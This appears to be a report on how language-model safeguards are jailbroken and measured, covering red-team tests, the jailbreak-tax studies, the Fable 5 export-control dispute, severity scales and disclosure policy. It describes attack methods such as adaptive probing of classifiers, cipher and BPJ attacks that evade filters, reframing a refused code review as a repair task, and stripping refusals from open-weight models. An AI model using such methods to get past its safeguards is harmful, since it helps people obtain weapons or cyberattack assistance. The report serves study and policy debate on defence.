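Differences between the tests explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when UK AISI had found them in every round of its tests. FAR.AI ran a static test, while UK AISI's experts used the classifiers' verdicts to adapt their attacks. UK AISI's experts also worked on long cyber tasks, whereas FAR.AI sent a single message with at most a scripted follow-up. UK AISI tested before launch, and OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it reported, so FAR.AI faced a somewhat stronger system.

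Other people have also succeeded by adapting their approach. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which Cisco researchers got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Some of the answers were potentially dangerous, but a few such answers don't amount to a universal jailbreak, and it's hard to compare this result with the others without knowing how many attempts failed.

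### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed rule for developers, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no jailbreak that is already known or easy to build from the common building blocks should reliably get a model to give usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI bases the standard on defences that other companies already use, such as input and output filters, activation probes, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before the user sees an answer.

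A model that fails the standard has weaknesses that its developer could have fixed with published methods. Because the standard is low, the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more worrying than a failure against UK AISI's experts would be. An adaptive attacker may still jailbreak a model that passes, and FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Weak safeguards at one company also reduce the protection that other companies' safeguards provide, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If Fable 5 refuses, the attacker can try Grok 4.5, which F5 Labs scored at 53.80% for capability, against 59.90% for Fable 5. Better safeguards at the leading companies therefore protect against misuse of abilities that only their models have. When a less protected model has the same ability, the difficulty of misusing it depends on that model's safeguards.

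### Gray Swan's tracker

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated in December 2026. Two of its 17 benchmarks cover 54 models each and measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the results for three models from November.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
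| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The rates are low, but they apply to a single attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one success on chemical weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts vary too much for these figures to be forecasts, and one success would not give the attacker a universal jailbreak. The tracker's percentages and FAR.AI's counts therefore measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

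Gray Swan takes its test attacks from public competitions, so a new model probably faces many attacks that people developed on other models. In the competitions themselves, people can adapt their attacks to the model they are targeting. In the one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt still varied widely between models, from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

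Gray Swan's competitions collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these figures aren't pure jailbreak rates. A model can resist its user's jailbreaks well and still follow an instruction planted in material it reads. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for prompt injection, and its chemical and biological benchmarks are a better guide to jailbreaks.

### Open-weight models

Some open-weight models are now very hard to jailbreak through text alone. In *aiXamine*, two Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against the PAIR attack, higher than any closed model tested, and OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model scored 88. These results suggest that careful training can make a model resist published attacks without an external filter. They don't show that open-weight models lead today, because the closed models tested are older than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

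That resistance protects models run as a service, but it does little against someone who downloads the weights. They can remove the refusals with cheap, well-known methods, switch off any filter, and keep using the altered copy after the developer releases a fix. UK AISI found that attacks on open-weight models were much faster than attacks on well-defended closed models, and took about as long as attacks on the less well-defended companies and topics. The summary published with Davies's talk puts the difference between open-weight and well-defended closed models at 15 times, although he didn't give that figure in the talk.

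FAR.AI's own methods show how easily people can use jailbroken models. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, write many of their harmful test requests. They also had it answer every test request ten times, to establish what a harmful answer should contain.

UK AISI's report put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in capability. If that gap persists, a closed model's safeguards can delay access to a new ability by only about that long, because people can then get it from an open-weight model without working safeguards.

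Developers could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, since a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on this approach in open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools, not chat models. Filtering the data removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but the protection didn't necessarily survive further fine-tuning.

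## How much harm does a jailbreak make possible?

The damage a jailbreak can do depends on whether the jailbroken model still answers well and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. In 2025, researchers found that some jailbreaks made a model much worse at the tasks they got it to do. By 2026, the strongest attack reduced the best tested model's accuracy by only about 2%. Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere became a political question in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

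### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

Souly and colleagues noticed, while testing StrongREJECT, that jailbreaks tend to lower the quality of answers. This loss is hard to measure on dangerous questions, because few people can tell whether a weapon design would work. Researchers also need an unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on Anthropic's own refusal training, and reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking while keeping the arithmetic the same. They then applied eight attacks and calculated

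tax = (b − j) / b,

where b is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and j is its accuracy on the questions it answered after the jailbreak. Refusals don't count towards j, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, to about 8%. Nikolić's team had told the attacker model to change only the text around the question. Fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking largely preserved accuracy, which shows that the model hadn't lost the ability to solve the problems when it learned to refuse.

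Wrong answers could still look convincing to someone who didn't know the right ones. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a problem about drug shipments in detail but arrived at a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, had no clear relation to an attack's success rate or to the difficulty of the questions. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and Tree of Attacks both got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

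Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of drawing out the model's best answer, such as asking it to criticise its first attempt, and kept the highest score.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
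|---|---|---|
| Models | Three sizes of Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | 8, including PAIR, GCG and many-shot | 28, of which 19 use ciphers |
| Questions | Mathematics and multiple-choice biology | Multiple-choice science |
| Main result | Loss of up to 92%, depending on the attack | Average loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 |
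| Effect of a more capable model | No clear reduction | Smaller losses |

The figure for Opus 4.6 applies when it reasons at maximum length. In that setting, the jailbroken model still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. Nikolić's largest performance losses came from PAIR and Tree of Attacks, which use a language model to write each prompt. Zhu tested only fixed templates, which include neither. Both studies found attacks that leave the question intact and reduce the model's performance only slightly. These were many-shot jailbreaking in Nikolić's study, and GCG suffixes and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) in Zhu's.

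Capability also matters more for some attacks than for others. A model has to decode a cipher before it can answer the question inside, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Role play needs no decoding, which may be why larger Llama models didn't retain more of their accuracy under PAIR. Alternatively, greater capability may help only in models more capable than Llama 3.1. Neither study shows how much PAIR would reduce Opus 4.6's accuracy.

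Differences in question format make the accuracy losses harder to compare. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%, so a model that normally scores 80% would lose only about 69% of its accuracy even if a jailbreak reduced it to guessing. Nikolić's mathematics problems offered no options to guess from, so losses there could approach 100%.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it less capable. Anthropic has little to gain from this conclusion, since worse answers from jailbroken models would have been an extra layer of protection it didn't have to build. UK AISI's expert testers had also found that jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as unprotected ones.

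The result for BPJ, an automated attack, is the most worrying. Zhu's team ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers with 25 harmful biology prompts, and 92–100% of exchanges got past the classifiers on three protected models. Each model lost less than 5% of its accuracy under the attack, and versions that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy more. By contrast, a complicated cipher that evaded the classifier 52–92% of the time reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

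These figures have two limitations. The evasion rate counts every exchange that the classifier let through, which could include some where the model itself refused. Zhu's team measured accuracy only on the harmless questions and assumed that the results carry over to harmful ones.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long project. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, and the attacker can't detect mistakes. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a 2% loss of accuracy at each step it falls to 28%, with a 7.7% loss to 16%, and with a 33.1% loss to 0.6%. In a preliminary test on a longer task that Opus 4.6 carried out as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. This is much more than the loss on single questions, and mistakes building up over the task may be the reason. An attacker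 who can test each result and try again would lose less.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

Amazon researchers soon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who said she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read their report. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her account in *The Once And Future Fable #3* (2026). The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when asked to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

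At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put both models under export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that queried Fable 5 every minute or so, and he recorded that his access ended at 9:59 that evening (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

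Anthropic objected the same day, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and said other public models had the same abilities. It had also warned at launch that someone would probably jailbreak Fable 5 in some way.

The government presented the order as a way to get a safety problem fixed. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), by the news agency ANI, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. He urged the company to cooperate so the government could lift the controls quickly. A Pentagon official also backed the order.

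Other officials made broader complaints to the news site Axios, which The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* (2026) summarises. They accused Anthropic of ignoring a recent executive order on voluntary government oversight by releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the body that could have approved it. One official also said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. That is true of every developer, since UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

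More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could find software flaws too, and that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026) cites a letter from Lutnick reportedly saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Late in June the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, reportedly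 because of similar concerns.

### How much rests on Anthropic's word?

After the order, Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tried could do this, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

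Outsiders have confirmed only some of the company's account.

| Anthropic's claim | Outside support |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | The open letter says that several other models can do the same kind of work |
| Even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit | Anthropic's own tests only |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's own tests only |
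| Government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Lutnick said that the government had helped analyse and approve Fable 5, but didn't repeat this verdict |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | FAR.AI's leaderboard search found none in July |

The 99% figure is plausible, because developers can often block a technique once they have examples of it. But it covers only one technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how much its testers varied the wording. The company acknowledges that blocking the technique also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding.

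Anthropic's account of the jailbreak also became more detailed. On 12 June the company mentioned a small number of known, minor flaws, and on 30 June it added the exploit code. Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs, which could be the same code, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

The evidence favours Anthropic on how serious Amazon's findings were. Moussouris, who had read the report, thought it should never have led to export controls, although she had also campaigned to lift them. But the safeguard did fail, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers described it differently. Rewording requests in the past tense exposed the same weakness in 2024.

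The tests also don't resolve the most serious concern the government could have. Strong and weak models will both find easy flaws, so comparing them on easy code can't show what the technique would make possible on hard code. Someone would have to test it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

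### Scales for the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because governments and companies had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. One earlier system, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, multiplies four shares by fixed weights:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × F).

V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models and S the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works. F is the quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an output quality of 80% scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula measures how widely a technique works, but not whether the answers give an attacker anything new.

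In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors first score the capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, they also score how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. As SecurityBrief UK explains, they add up the four scores, and the total sets the minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if the rules understate the danger, but can't lower it.

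A jailbreak's rating can change over time because it depends on what existing tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before then would have scored highly. Today the same output would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft but does not confirm that Anthropic helped to write it.

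The Forum scores four dimensions from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The last column of the table gives illustrative scores for Amazon's technique, since neither the Forum nor Anthropic has published a rating.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards | 0 on Anthropic's evidence |
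| Capability scope | One action or target only | Two or more unrelated kinds of cyber work | 1, as it worked on several pieces of code |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must guide each attack | A novice can run an automated attack | 1, as it took several manual steps |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3, after the press coverage |

The last three scores could reasonably be a point higher or lower, but that would barely change the rating. Capability gain sets both the minimum and maximum rating, so a technique with a gain of 0 gets the lowest rating however easy it is to find and use. If the gain were 2 or 3, the same publicity would make the jailbreak urgent, because many people could copy it. The rating depends on whether assessors score what Amazon demonstrated or what the technique might unlock on harder code. Anthropic scored the demonstration,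 but a cautious government might assume a high gain until someone had tested the technique on harder code.

Assessors must also decide which tools count as existing ones. Tom's Hardware gives the example of jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic. An attacker gains little from this, because they can buy the service on the black market or use another model with weaker safeguards. That is a fair description of the attacker's options, but counting the weaker model lets one company's poor safeguards lower the rating of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for under $300, so a jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities in a better-protected model might count as no gain. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic avoided this problem by pointing to models that did the work without a jailbreak.

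The Forum still expects companies to handle a finding rated zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

### Misuse outside tests

Public evidence that criminals or terrorists have benefited from jailbreaks is still limited. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites two cases. The terrorist group Boko Haram has reportedly trained members to jailbreak models for help troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks in their work.

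These cases show that dangerous people want to get past refusals and have put effort into learning how. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how accurate the answers were or whether the attackers could have managed without them. A willingness to use a biological weapon is also far from the ability to make one. The known cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so they can't show how common such misuse is.

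Rating jailbreaks mainly by what they offer experts may understate how much they help novices. Anthropic's scale gives its highest score for capability gain to output that matches or greatly speeds up expert work, but a group with little technical skill might benefit from much less capable output. The scale covers only cyberattacks. A version for biology would probably have to give more weight to novices, since they are the people Anthropic's biology filters mainly aim to stop.

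The harm also depends on what the jailbroken system can access. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that companies should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. Someone must still act on the text a jailbroken chatbot produces, whereas a jailbroken agent with access to customer records or business software could do damage itself. Microsoft therefore recommends limiting what agents can access and requiring human approval for sensitive actions.

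### Who should hear about a jailbreak?

A developer can fix a jailbreak only after learning about it, and outside researchers find many of them. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report what they find. Testing for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use, and legal protections for security research may not cover this testing.

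OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their reports by criteria they can't see. Anthropic forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

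Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method or to learn whether anyone had acted on a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

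Google's argument is partly right. A first repair can be quick, as Peng and colleagues showed, but making it precise can take longer.

Legal risk may also discourage companies from answering. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help people who later sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible motive, but don't show that it explains why any particular company didn't answer.

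They want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and share jailbreaks and fixes with one another. Under their proposal, harmful answers and full prompts would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies about the problem. Later, an independent clearing house would grade reports and coordinate fixes. Their model for it is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the center reports about AI systems.

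A software patch usually closes one identifiable flaw, whereas a repaired filter may still let through variants of the same jailbreak. Even a general description could therefore help attackers after the fix, which gives companies some reason to keep details secret for longer. That doesn't justify keeping them from governments and other affected developers, who need them to protect their own systems. It also doesn't justify letting a company alone judge how severe a jailbreak is, since a low rating spares it embarrassment and perhaps a bounty payment. Gleave has an interest too, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and would probably gain from a larger role for outside testers.

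Anthropic has moved furthest towards these proposals, but only for cyber jailbreaks. After Fable 5's suspension, it opened an unpaid reporting programme that anyone can use without signing an NDA. Researchers can warn other companies and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect the difference from its biology programme is due more to outside pressure than to the level of risk, and they want Anthropic to open a similar channel for weapons.
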